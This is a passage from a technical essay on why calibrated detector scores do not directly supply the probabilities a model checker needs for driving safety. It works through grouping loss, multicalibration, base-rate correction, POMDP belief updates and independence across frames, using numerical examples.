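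Accuracy doesn't reveal this error. A box is at least as likely to be right as wrong both by day and at night, so accepting every box is already the best decision. Recalibration can't remove the error, because a recalibration map's only input is the score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that no such map lowers the grouping loss, and that merging scores with different frequencies raises it.

Grouping loss is hard to measure because each image has only one label and $Q$ is unknown. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound. They sort a classifier's answers into 15 bins by score. Within each bin, a decision tree uses the network's internal features to split the images into regions where the answers are right more or less often. They then measure the fraction of right answers in each region on images that the tree was not fitted to. If a bin with 70% right answers splits into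 equal regions with 60% and 80%, the grouping loss in that bin is at least 0.1² = 0.01. The result is only a lower bound because it misses differences within a region. They also subtract the variation caused by chance and by the width of the bins.

They tested networks trained on ImageNet photographs on ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 images of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of objects. The table gives some of their results, and its last column shows results on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

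| Network | Calibration loss, raw | Calibration loss, recalibrated | Grouping loss, recalibrated (at least) | Same, ordinary ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.060 | 0.002 |
| ViT L-16 | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.002 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.057 | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.000 |

For ConvNeXt Large, a grouping loss of 0.060 means that the recalibrated scores were typically at least 0.24 away from the true probabilities. The recalibration map came from labelled ImageNet-R images, so it used labels from the new conditions, as the last section recommended. Recalibration corrected the scores on average but didn't account for differences between images. For example, sketches were easier than average for the networks, and tattoos and embroidery were harder.

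The near-zero values on ordinary ImageNet are encouraging for anyone whose images resemble the training data, but a lower bound near zero doesn't rule out grouping loss. Mixing conditions can also hide grouping loss. For ConvNeXt Large, the bound was 0.031 when all the images had artificial snow, but 0.016 when each image had one of 19 corruptions at random. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suspect that the effects of different corruptions partly cancel.

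The earlier results on box size and position suggest that detectors have the same problem as these classifiers. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* reports that the problem also reduces accuracy. If large and small boxes with the same score are correct at different rates, the detector ranks its boxes in the wrong order, and calibrating each size group separately can improve the ranking.

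### Calibration for many groups at once

The obvious reply is to calibrate separately for day, night and every other group that matters. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) developed this idea for predictions about people. If a lender assigned everyone in a poor district the district's average probability of repaying a loan, the predictions would be calibrated for the district but unfair to the residents who were likely to repay.

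Their remedy is multicalibration. The engineer chooses a family of groups, such as night images, rain, small boxes and boxes near the edge of the image. The groups may overlap, and the family can include combinations such as small boxes at night. A score is multicalibrated with tolerance $\alpha$ if, for every group $G$ in the family and every score $v$,

$$\bigl|\,E[\,Q \mid G,\ S = v\,] - v\,\bigr| \le \alpha,$$

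apart from a small fraction of cases in each group, because some scores are too rare to check. The algorithm looks for a group and a score that break this condition, shifts the scores of those cases towards the observed frequency, and repeats until it finds no more violations. In the day and night example, it would move the night boxes from 0.8 to 0.5 and the daytime boxes to 0.95.

This needs a lot of labelled data. Suppose a group makes up 5% of all boxes and its scores are spread evenly over ten levels. Getting 400 boxes at each level, enough for a margin of about 0.05, then takes 80,000 labelled boxes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a number of labelled cases proportional to

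$$\frac{\log(\text{number of groups})}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}$$

is sufficient, where $\gamma$ is the share of the data in the smallest group. Adding groups is cheap by this formula. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 40 groups defined by one attribute and 77,520 defined by four, but the larger family needs only three times as many cases if its groups are no smaller. In practice they would be smaller, and that is expensive. Reducing $\gamma$ from 10% to 1% multiplies the number of cases by 32, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. Real data may need fewer cases than this, since the formula covers the worst case.

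The running time of their general algorithm grows in proportion to the number of groups, so the larger family would take about 1,900 times as long. They also show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm can avoid a steep increase for every family.

Another of their theorems limits how much accuracy multicalibration can lose. The new predictor's average squared distance from the true probabilities exceeds the original's by less than $6\alpha$. With a tolerance $\alpha$ of 0.05, that limit is 0.3, which is too loose to be useful because even a constant score of 0.5 has a squared distance of at most 0.25. A tolerance of 0.01 makes the limit useful but, by the formula above, requires about 7,000 times as much data as a tolerance of 0.05.

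The guarantee cannot cover every possible subgroup. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that this would essentially require perfect predictions, which a small sample can't support. For a car, I would start with the few groups named in its safety requirement. Multicalibration over day and night calibrates the scores for night driving, but calibration may still differ between wet and dry nights.

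### What labelled data can guarantee without assumptions

Even ordinary calibration is hard to guarantee without assumptions about the detector. *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) studies what recalibration can guarantee for every possible network and every possible population of images and labels. Under such a distribution-free guarantee, the recalibrated score of a new case lies within $\varepsilon$ of the observed frequency for that score with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the chance of failure. Ideally, $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero as the labelled data grow.

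Platt scaling and temperature scaling provably cannot achieve this. Both methods map different raw scores to different recalibrated scores, so a guarantee about the recalibrated score is also a guarantee about the label frequency at each exact raw score. A detector's scores have many decimal places and rarely repeat, so there is usually at most one label per score.

To see why this is a serious problem, imagine two populations. In one, half the boxes are correct at every score. In the other, all boxes with a score of 0.80012 are correct, all boxes with 0.80013 are wrong, and correctness keeps changing erratically from one score to the next. A sample without repeated scores looks the same in both cases, but the right recalibrated value is 0.5 in the first population and 0 or 1 in the second. Gupta and colleagues show that $2\varepsilon$ must be at least $0.5-\alpha$. With a 10% chance of failure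 ($\alpha = 0.1$), $\varepsilon$ can't go below 0.2, however many labels the engineer collects.

Real detectors are unlikely to behave like the second population, and the theorem doesn't contradict the good results for Platt scaling on Deformable DETR. It does imply that those results depend on the frequencies following a reasonably smooth curve, and someone has to justify that assumption about the detector.

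Binning avoids the limit because it gives all the scores in a range the same value. Ten bins require only ten frequency estimates, and each bin can have thousands of labels. Gupta and colleagues show that if each of ten bins holds 1,000 labelled boxes and 80% of the boxes in one bin are correct, that bin's true frequency is within 0.06 of 0.80, with a 10% chance that any of the ten bounds fails. They recommend choosing the bin edges on a separate part of the data so that the bins hold about equally many boxes. Isotonic regression also merges scores, so the impossibility proof doesn't apply to it.

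Merging scores into bins adds a little grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that, for a score that was already calibrated, $N$ bins of equal width add at most $1/(4N^2)$. For ten bins, this is 0.0025, compared with the 0.039 they measured for ConvNeXt Tiny.

The bound assumes that the labelled boxes and the future ones are independent draws from the same population, so a thousand boxes around the same parked van don't count as a thousand independent samples. A similar guarantee holds under covariate shift if the importance weights are known exactly, but the bound then grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. In the earlier example, the hazy boxes had a weight of 4 and the sharp ones 0.57, which multiplies the bound by 49.

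According to Gupta and colleagues, a score is perfectly calibrated if and only if the cases can be sorted into groups so that each case's score is the frequency of the property in its group. At one extreme, each group contains only identical images, and the score equals $Q$. At the other, all images form one group, and every case gets the overall frequency, like the constant score of 0.3 in the earlier example.

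### One recorded frame

A single frame is harder to place in a group than a set of drives. When someone checks a recorded video, the pedestrian is either in the lane in frame 212 or not, and no further recording will change that. If 0.8 is a frequency, it must be the frequency in some larger class of frames, and the frame belongs to many of them:

| Class | Fraction with a pedestrian |
|---|---|
| All frames scored 0.8 | 0.80 |
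| Those taken at night | 0.50 |
| Those taken at night near a bus stop | 0.75 |
| This frame alone | 0 or 1 |

All of these invented figures could be correct at once. Philosophers call the choice between them the reference class problem. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) contrasts a "groupist" approach, which starts from group frequencies and works towards the individual, with an "individualist" one, which starts from individual probabilities. In a passage quoted in *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024), he notes that the groupist's individual risk depends on the choice of background variables.

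A natural rule is to use the narrowest class that has enough data. That works for the first three rows of the table if someone has labelled enough frames near bus stops. It fails when two classes overlap but neither contains the other. Suppose a pedestrian appears in 50% of the night frames scored 0.8 and in 90% of the shopping-street frames with that score, but there are only six labelled frames from that street at night. The two percentages don't determine how often a pedestrian appears in frames that belong to both classes.

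This problem often affects verification of a car less than verification of a single video. A requirement such as "on night drives in this city, the car stops in time in 99.9% of cases" concerns a set of drives, so it specifies the reference class. Anyone can check a frequency of 0.50 within that class by labelling more frames. To read the score as a frequency here, the engineer only needs to calibrate on the class in the requirement rather than on whatever data happened to be available.

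For a single recorded clip, the Bayesian reading seems a better fit. A probability of 0.8 is then a degree of belief, such as how strongly someone believes that frame 212 contains a pedestrian, which can be measured by the odds at which they would bet on it. This reading doesn't require repeated trials, and the probability can reflect everything the person knows. Someone who knows that the clip was filmed at night can lower the 0.8 to 0.5. If the transition probabilities express a person's beliefs about a video, including how the frames depend on one another, the satisfaction probability is how strongly that person should believe that the video satisfies the formula. This is a legitimate use of a model checker, but the result is only as good as the beliefs.

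Beliefs can be consistent, meaning they obey the laws of probability, and still be poorly calibrated. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a forecaster with consistent beliefs is certain of being well calibrated in the long run. The forecaster therefore assigns zero probability to lasting overconfidence, even though tests often find overconfidence. Dawid called the implications "destructive" for the theory that beliefs need only be consistent. An engineer who adopts a detector's scores as beliefs still has to compare them with labelled data.

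The theorem also assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, but a dash cam gets no such feedback. If the same dark shape appears in 100 frames and the belief is 0.8 for each, the fraction of frames with a pedestrian will be 0 or 1, not 0.8, although the beliefs may be reasonable.

The reference class problem returns when we ask where the 0.8 should come from. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects versions of all the main interpretations of probability, including the subjectivist one. He thinks the other versions escape it by leaving unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) likewise holds that the choice between interpretations is secondary to the question of which objective facts should constrain a person's beliefs.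 The person betting on frame 212 still has to decide whether the relevant fact is the 80% for all frames, the 50% for night frames or the 75% near bus stops.

Calibration within a well-chosen group doesn't settle this either. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) criticizes the common claim that a risk score "means the same" for everyone if it is calibrated within each group. It argues that people who make this claim infer a probability for one person from a fact about a group without justifying the step. Frame 212 is both a night frame and a frame near a bus stop, and calibration for night frames doesn't determine which of these facts matters.

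*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) takes a more hopeful view of systems that make very many predictions. It argues that scale helps because statistical tools can efficiently reduce the disagreement between reference classes across the predictions as a whole, although they can't solve the problem for one individual. Multicalibration takes a similar approach. Ideally, a score would stay right however one divides the data, but the paper notes that nobody can find or even verify such a score with finite data.

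I think this is enough for most engineering purposes. An engineer who wants to know how often the video search makes mistakes is asking about many clips and can test the answer. The claim that *this* clip satisfies the rule with probability 0.8 can't be tested this way, and it should at least come with the class of clips used to derive the number.

### A box is not a scene

Suppose the reference class is settled and the box scores are calibrated within it. A score is still not the probability that a pedestrian is in the lane, because it applies to a single box and that proposition is about the whole scene. The table shows 10,000 invented frames, each with at most one box in the lane.

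| Pedestrian box in the lane | Frames | Correct boxes | Frames with a pedestrian in the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0.8 | 600 | 480 (80%) | 540 (90%) |
| Scored 0.5 | 400 | 200 (50%) | 260 (65%) |
| None | 9,000 | – | 270 (3%) |

The box scores are perfectly calibrated. But if a video automaton uses them as probabilities, and uses 0 for frames with no box, the expected number of frames containing a pedestrian is about 680. The actual number is 1,070, and a quarter of those frames have no box.

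These missed pedestrians have no score to calibrate, which matters most in bad conditions. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that when a detector in Oksuz and colleagues' work was tested on unfamiliar driving images, most of its errors were missed objects. It also cites Kuzucu and colleagues' test on foggy streets, where recalibration improved the scores but the boxes were still less accurate than in clear weather. Neither work guarantees a limit on the share of objects missed in the new conditions.

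Extending the calibration test to empty places isn't straightforward. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) raises the question of how many non-objects an empty image contains. *Towards Safe, Real-Time Systems* (2022) shows that a Brier score over all labels and detections can favour a detector that puts many low-scoring boxes on empty road over one that correctly puts none there. Restricting the Brier score to detections avoids this but again leaves out missed objects.

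The first two rows of the table show the opposite error. Of the 120 frames with a wrong box scored 0.8, 60 contain a pedestrian anyway, so a wrong box doesn't mean that the lane is empty. The box may overlap the pedestrian too little to count as correct, or the detector may have missed a second pedestrian. This can happen through non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring of several overlapping boxes and removes the rest. Suppose a tight box around a pedestrian scores 0.6, while a larger box that also takes in a pushchair scores 0.8. The software keeps the larger box, which is wrong by the overlap rule, and deletes the correct one. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) lists this as one of the ways detectors miss objects and attributes it to badly calibrated scores, because the better-placed box should have scored higher.

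Yang and colleagues make this mistake when they use one minus the fraction of correct detections as the probability that a proposition is false. For the boxes scored 0.8 in the table, this puts the probability of an empty lane at 0.2, but the observed frequency is 0.1.

With several boxes in the lane, calibration doesn't determine the probability that at least one is correct. If two boxes are around different shapes, and boxes like each of them are correct 60% of the time, that probability can be anything from 0.6 to 1. It is 0.6 if the two are always right or wrong together, 0.84 if they are independent, and 1 if one is right whenever the other is wrong.

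The engineer can avoid these problems by calibrating on frames. To do this, the engineer chooses a summary of the detector's output, such as the highest pedestrian score in the lane, or "no box" if there is none, and counts how many labelled frames contain a pedestrian in the lane for each value of that summary. The last column of the table is such a count. This method requires labels for whole frames, including the 9,000 without a box, and a separate count for every proposition.

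### Labels and requirements

All of these counts compare the detector with what annotators wrote down, which may differ from the property in the requirement. Yang and colleagues, for example, define a detection as correct if the object is in the image, but their ImageNet test used one label per photograph. If a photograph labelled "dog" also shows a tennis ball, the test counts a detection of the ball as wrong even though it meets their definition. Their fitted curve may therefore be too low for objects that often appear in the background.

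For a car, the more serious difference is between what is visible in an image and what is on the road. Annotators can't mark a child who is completely hidden behind a parked van. If the detector finds nothing there either, the frame counts as a correct "no pedestrian". That is adequate for a requirement about visible pedestrians, but not for a requirement that the car never hits anyone. Suppose 3% of the frames where the detector draws no box contain a labeled pedestrian, and another 1% contain only a pedestrian nobody could see. The probability that a pedestrian is present in such a frame is then 0.04, but more labels of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.03 more precise. To find the missing 1%, the engineer needs another source of information, such as a second camera or later frames in which the child steps out.

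## Does the model need the probability of the world given the image, or of the detection given the world?

Suppose the engineer has solved all these problems, and 0.8 is the probability that a pedestrian is in the lane given the camera image. The engineer still shouldn't use 0.8 as p in the braking chain, because p is the probability that the detector reports a pedestrian given that one is in the lane.

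The two probabilities can differ widely. In Mahin and colleagues' night images, 78% of YOLOv8m's pedestrian boxes were correct, but the detector found only 32% of the pedestrians. The braking chain gives a collision in about one run in twenty if p is 0.78, and in nearly one in two if p is 0.32.

### Before the drive and during it

The model needs the probability of each detector output given the true state of the world, such as a pedestrian in the lane 20 metres ahead. There are no images to start from, because the model checker has to cover drives that haven't happened, and what the camera will record depends on the weather, the street and the car's earlier actions.

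Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built such a model for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an airplane on the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates the plane's position from a camera image. The same position can produce many different images, depending on light and weather, so they treat the camera as a random map $c$ from states to images. They then replace the camera and the network $f$ with a single table of probabilities,

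$$\alpha(s, \hat{s}) = P_{x \sim c(s)}\bigl[f(x) = \hat{s}\bigr],$$

the probability that the network's estimate is $\hat{s}$ when the true state is $s$. They estimate these probabilities by counting on labelled images.

They divide the plane's heading error into three classes. When the true class was 1, the network estimated 1 for 2,010 of 2,101 images, or 95.7%. But it also estimated 1 for 2,350 images from the other classes, so only 46.1% of its 4,360 estimates of class 1 were right. The PRISM model of the taxiing plane needs the probability of the estimate given the true class, which is 0.957 here. A calibrated confidence score for these estimates would average 0.461.

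The 46.1% also depends on how often the plane is in each class. If all three classes were equally common, 70% of the estimates of class 1 would be right, although the network would still classify 95.7% of class 1 cases correctly.

Transition probabilities also depend on the car's controller. Badithela's thesis chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* defines each one as the sum of the probabilities of all detector outputs that lead the controller to make that transition. Suppose a detector labels 70% of the pedestrians in the lane as pedestrians and 20% as cyclists, and misses the rest. The probability that the car brakes for a pedestrian in the lane is then 0.9 if the controller brakes for both labels, but 0.7 if it brakes only for the pedestrian label.

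The value of p depends on the score threshold below which the software drops boxes. Suppose half the images of pedestrians produce a score of 0.95 and the other half a score of 0.55. The detector reports every pedestrian at a threshold of 0.5 but only half of them at 0.6, so raising the threshold lowers p from 1 to 0.5 without changing any score.

The video-search systems and the probabilistic logic shield start from a given image, recorded or live, so they need the probability of the world given the image. A detector's score at least estimates that probability, but it can only be right for a certain base rate, meaning how common the object is.

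### The same detector where pedestrians are rare

Bayes' rule connects the two directions:

$$P(\text{pedestrian} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{pedestrian})\,P(\text{pedestrian})}{P(\text{report})}$$

Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian in 90% of the scenes that contain one and in 10% of the scenes that don't. The table shows what happens in 10,000 scenes at two base rates.

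| Scenes with a pedestrian | Correct reports | False reports | P(report given pedestrian) | P(pedestrian given report) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 90 | 990 | 0.90 | 0.083 |

In the first row, both probabilities are 0.90, but only because half the scenes contain a pedestrian and the detector makes both kinds of error equally often. An engineer who tests on such balanced data could easily mistake one probability for the other. In the second row, most reports are false, even though the detector is as good at finding pedestrians as before. The braking chain still gives a collision probability of 0.01 with p = 0.90, but it would give 0.84 with p = 0.083, the correct probability of a pedestrian given a report.

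The base rate affects a confidence score in the same way. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of scenes with and without pedestrians gives an image a score of 0.9, and this score is calibrated for the training data. The odds of a pedestrian are then 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. The odds before anyone looked at the image were 1 to 1, so the image itself multiplied them by 9. This factor is the likelihood ratio,

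$$\frac{P(\text{image} \mid \text{pedestrian})}{P(\text{image} \mid \text{no pedestrian})} = 9.$$

If 1% of scenes where the car drives contain a pedestrian, the odds of a pedestrian before looking at the image are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, a probability of 1/12, or about 0.083. The raw score of 0.9 is almost eleven times too high.

A score of 0.9 would be much stronger evidence if the network had trained on data where 1% of scenes contain a pedestrian. The image would then have raised the odds from 1:99 to 9:1, a likelihood ratio of 891. An engineer therefore can't interpret a score without knowing the base rate in the training data.

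### Correcting the base rate

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the correction for any number of classes. If $q_i$ is the score for class $i$, $\pi_i$ its old base rate and $\pi_i'$ its new one, the corrected score is

$$q_i' = \frac{(\pi_i'/\pi_i)\,q_i}{\sum_j (\pi_j'/\pi_j)\,q_j}.$$

For the score of 0.9, the numerator is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. The denominator is this plus the "no pedestrian" term, 1.98 × 0.1 = 0.198, which makes 0.216, so the result is again 0.083. The same formula gives the drop from 0.90 to 0.50 on the industrial estate in the earlier example.

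This correction assumes that scenes with and without pedestrians each look as they did in the old data, though their proportions may change. Saerens and colleagues consider this assumption natural when the training examples were chosen by class, as in a medical study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people. It is less natural when a car moves to a new town. If scenes without pedestrians contain a misleading post twice as often there, the likelihood ratio for an image of a post falls from 9 to 4.5, and the correct probability is 0.043, not 0.083.

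If a detector's training gave some classes extra weight, the class frequencies in the training set are the wrong old base rates. If the engineer recalibrates the detector on labelled frames, the old base rate is the fraction of those frames that contain the object.

When nobody knows the new base rate, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled data. Their procedure starts with the old base rate, corrects all the scores, takes the average corrected score as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate settles. Suppose a network trained on balanced data gives 26 of 100 new scenes a score of 0.9 and the other 74 a score of 0.1. The average score, 0.308, becomes the first estimate of the new base rate. Correcting the original scores with it lowers the estimate to 0.243, the next round lowers it to 0.219, and later rounds approach 0.20. At that base rate, the corrected scores are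 0.69 and 0.027.

Saerens and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a network trained on two equally common classes. When the true base rate of one class was 10%, the average estimate was 14.7%, and the correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. With the true base rate, accuracy would have been 94.0%. On diabetes data, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.3%.

These results support the method for choosing a class, but they don't test whether the corrected scores are accurate probabilities. An error of a few percentage points in the base rate matters more for rare objects. If the true rate is 1% and the estimate is 5%, a score of 0.9 is corrected to 0.32 instead of 0.083. For a model checker, it would be safer to estimate the base rate by counting pedestrians in a sample of labelled frames.

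### Dividing by the base rate in speech recognition

Speech researchers faced the same problem when they first combined neural networks with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a Markov chain whose states nobody can observe directly, together with the probability of each observation in each state. In speech recognition, the states stand for phonemes (speech sounds), and each observation is a short slice of the recording. The model needs the probability of the slice given the phoneme, but a neural network classifier gives the probability of the phoneme given the slice.

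The solution was to divide each network output by the base rate of its phoneme, also called its prior. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{phoneme} \mid \text{slice})}{P(\text{phoneme})} = \frac{P(\text{slice} \mid \text{phoneme})}{P(\text{slice})}.$$

The right-hand side is a scaled likelihood. Its denominator is unknown but the same for every phoneme, so it doesn't affect which sequence of words fits the recording best. Suppose a network gives 0.6 to a phoneme that makes up 12% of speech and 0.3 to one that makes up 1%. The scaled likelihoods are 5 and 30, so the slice is six times as probable under the rarer phoneme, even though its score is lower.

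*A Continuous Speech Recognition System Embedding MLP into HMM* (Bourlard and Morgan, 1989) measured the effect on German sentences with a vocabulary of about 900 words. The table shows the word recognition rates for one speaker.

| Network input | Outputs used directly | Outputs divided by priors |
|---|---|---|
| One slice | 27.3% | 49.7% |
| Nine slices | 40.9% | 51.9% |

The division slightly reduced the network's accuracy on single slices, so the raw outputs would have looked better in a test of the network alone. Bourlard and Morgan suspected that the problem arose partly because phoneme frequencies differed between the training and test sentences.

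*Hybrid HMM/ANN Systems for Speech Recognition*, a later overview by the same two researchers, explains how such a mismatch arises. The Markov model's pronunciation dictionary and word-order statistics already imply how common each phoneme is. The network outputs also reflect how common each phoneme was in the training recordings, so using them directly combines two sets of frequencies that may disagree. The overview recommends dividing the outputs by the phoneme priors as generally safer, with care for phonemes so rare that their estimated prior is close to zero. It also mentions experiments that didn't need the division, where the pronunciation models had been inferred from data.

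A scaled likelihood can't replace p in the braking chain either. It can be far above 1, and it compares how well different states explain a single image. Computing p from likelihoods would require adding up the probabilities of all the pedestrian images that lead to a report, and a score for one image doesn't provide those.

### Keeping both directions in one model

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) includes both the true state of the world and what the agent observes. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it as an MDP with a set of observations and an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. This function goes from the world to the detection. The agent doesn't know the state, so it keeps a belief $b$, a probability for each state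 given everything it has observed so far. After each action and observation it updates the belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{P(o \mid a,b)}$$

Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$. The sum gives the probability of $s'$ based on the old belief. The observation function weights this by the probability of the observation given $s'$, and the denominator makes the new belief sum to one.

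Suppose a car starts with a belief of 0.01 that a pedestrian is in the lane. Between two looks, a pedestrian in the lane stays there with probability 0.9, and one steps into an empty lane with probability 0.001. The predicted belief is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001, which is still about 0.01. The detector now reports a pedestrian, which happens with probability 0.9 if one is there and 0.1 if not. The update gives

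$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 0.083.$$

A second report raises the belief to 0.42, and a third raises it to 0.85. (This treats the errors at different looks as independent, which is doubtful if the same post causes all three reports.)

A car that used a score of 0.9 as its belief would put the probability of a pedestrian at 0.9 after both the first look and the third, because it would ignore both how rare pedestrians are and what it had seen before. Kaelbling and colleagues show how much earlier observations can matter, using a robot in a row of four squares, three of which look identical. The robot tries twice to move east and sees one of the identical squares each time, and its belief that it is in the easternmost square rises from 0.33 to 0.74.

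The opposite mistake is to use the score as $O$ without dividing by the prior. This is harmless if the network was trained on balanced classes, because dividing by equal priors doesn't change the resulting belief. A network trained where 1% of scenes contain a pedestrian would ideally give the same image a score of 0.083, which already accounts for the rarity of pedestrians. Multiplying this score by the predicted belief of 0.01 counts that rarity twice. The table shows the belief after the first look.

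| Treatment of the score | Balanced training | Training with 1% pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Use it as the belief | 0.90 | 0.083 |
| Multiply it by the predicted belief | 0.083 | 0.0009 |
| Divide it by the training prior, then multiply | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The 0.083 in the top row is right only because the predicted belief happens to equal the training prior. At the third look, the same network would still give 0.083, but the right belief is 0.85.

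In *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026) use image classifiers in the belief update because nobody can write down the probability of every possible camera image. In their example, a car at a junction has to recognise the colour of a traffic light. They acknowledge that softmax scores often differ from the probability of being correct, and apply temperature scaling. They also show that their update matches the standard one if the classifier is exact. But a classifier can only be exact for a particular mix of states. If 80% of the training images show a green light and the light at the junction is green half the time, the scores have to be corrected for the difference, even if they are exact for the training images.

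An observation function can also describe a detector without using its scores as probabilities. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022) gives each proposition two probabilities that perception returns "true", one for when the proposition is true and one for when it is false. Both can depend on the agent's location. *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) calls a classifier's outputs "confidence probabilities" but uses them only to select a class. The observation in its model is a fixed function of the state.

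POMDPs are much harder to verify than MDPs. Volk and colleagues note that the general problem is undecidable (no algorithm can solve every case), so Storm has no standard model-checking command for POMDPs. One can turn a POMDP into an MDP whose states are beliefs, but there are infinitely many beliefs, and Storm explores only some of them.

The problem is easier if the car's braking rule is already fixed, because the engineer only has to check that rule. Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the lane, as in the braking chain, and the car brakes when its belief that a pedestrian is there exceeds 0.05. A detection at the first look raises the belief to 0.083, so the car stops. If the detector misses the pedestrian at the first look and detects one at the second, the belief reaches only 0.018, and the car drives on. The probability of "always no collision" is therefore 0.90. Lowering the braking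 threshold to 0.015 raises it to 0.99, but the car then brakes more on empty roads. The model checker computes both probabilities from the probability of a detection when a pedestrian is there, while the car's software computes its beliefs about the world from the detections.

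## What happens when scores are multiplied over frames and propositions?

In the braking chain, the chance of missing the pedestrian at both looks is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Multiplying is correct only if a miss at the first look doesn't change the chance of a miss at the second. If the detector missed the pedestrian because of a dark coat, it will probably miss again a moment later, and the chance of a collision may be close to 0.1. The result for the whole drive can therefore be wrong even if the value of p is right for each look.

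Video automata multiply scores far more often, first across the propositions in each frame and then along every run of frames. Both steps assume that errors are independent, meaning that an error in one place does not change the chance of an error elsewhere.

### Propositions in the same frame

In an example from Sharan and colleagues, "cyclist turns" has a probability of 0.8 and "cyclist avoids obstacle" has a probability of 0.9 in one frame. The other propositions are certain, so the state in which both are true gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. But the cyclist turns to avoid the obstacle, so the two propositions are probably true or false together. If both probabilities are right, the probability that both propositions are true can be anything from 0.7 to 0.8. The error is small here, but it grows with the number of propositions. For five propositions with a probability of 0.9 each, the product is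 0.59, while the true probability that all five hold can be anything from 0.5 to 0.9.

Multiplication can also give positive probability to an impossible state even when both scores are correct. If the scores are 0.8 for "a dog" and 0.9 for "an animal", the state with a dog and no animal gets 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Recalibrating the scores can't fix this.

Neurosymbolic systems such as DeepProbLog usually make the same assumption about the facts in an image. Emile van Krieken and colleagues criticised it in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024). A traffic light illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the light is either red or green, and the image is so blurred that each is equally likely. Two independent probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25 to "both" and 0.25 to "neither". If the two probabilities are $r$ and $g$, the probability that exactly one colour is on is

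$$r(1-g) + g(1-r),$$

which reaches 1 only when one of them is 1 and the other is 0. Training that rewards the network for obeying the rule therefore pushes it towards a confident choice that the image doesn't support. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) takes up the connection with reasoning shortcuts.

*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) disputes the criticism, tracing van Krieken and colleagues' conclusions to a non-standard loss that omits negative examples. In its own experiments, the independence assumption helped learning by avoiding a winner-take-all effect, in which a network puts nearly all its probability on one of several allowed answers. This dispute is about how well networks learn, but a model checker also needs the right probability for each combination of facts. A probability of 0.25 that a light is both red and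 green is wrong however well the network has trained.

Neurosymbolic diffusion models, proposed by van Krieken and colleagues in 2025, assign the truth values over several steps, so the value for "green" can depend on the value already assigned to "red". This takes more computation because the probability of a combination of values is no longer a simple product.

### The same video at two frame rates

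Yang and colleagues make the number of frames per second adjustable. Suppose "no face is visible" has probability 0.99 in every frame of a 30-second clip. At one frame per second, the computed probability of "always no face" is 0.99³⁰ = 0.74. At ten frames per second, it is 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.05 for the same clip.

With their search threshold of 0.5, the clip passes at one frame per second and fails at ten. Any clip with these scores passes with 68 frames and fails with 69. Sampling fewer frames makes neighbouring frames less alike, but the software may miss a face that appears for half a second.

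The extra frames add little information. This is clearest in the system of Liang and colleagues, where each copied score enters the automaton as a separate step. If a frame scores 0.9 for a proposition and that score is copied to 20 later frames, the computed probability that the proposition always holds over this stretch of video is 0.9²¹ ≈ 0.11, even though the vision-language model answered only once.

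A 0.99 probability of no visible face in each frame only sets limits on the probability of "always no face". Over 30 frames, the 0.01 chances of a visible face add up to 0.30, so the probability of "always no face" is at least 0.70. It is at most 0.99, and it equals 0.99 if a face appears either in all the frames or in none. Over 300 frames, the upper limit is still 0.99, but the lower limit is zero.

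### Why the direction depends on the requirement

A single frame with a face violates "always no face". If such frames come in clusters, fewer clips contain one than if frames were independent, so assuming independence makes the computed probability too low for "always no face" and too high for "eventually a face".

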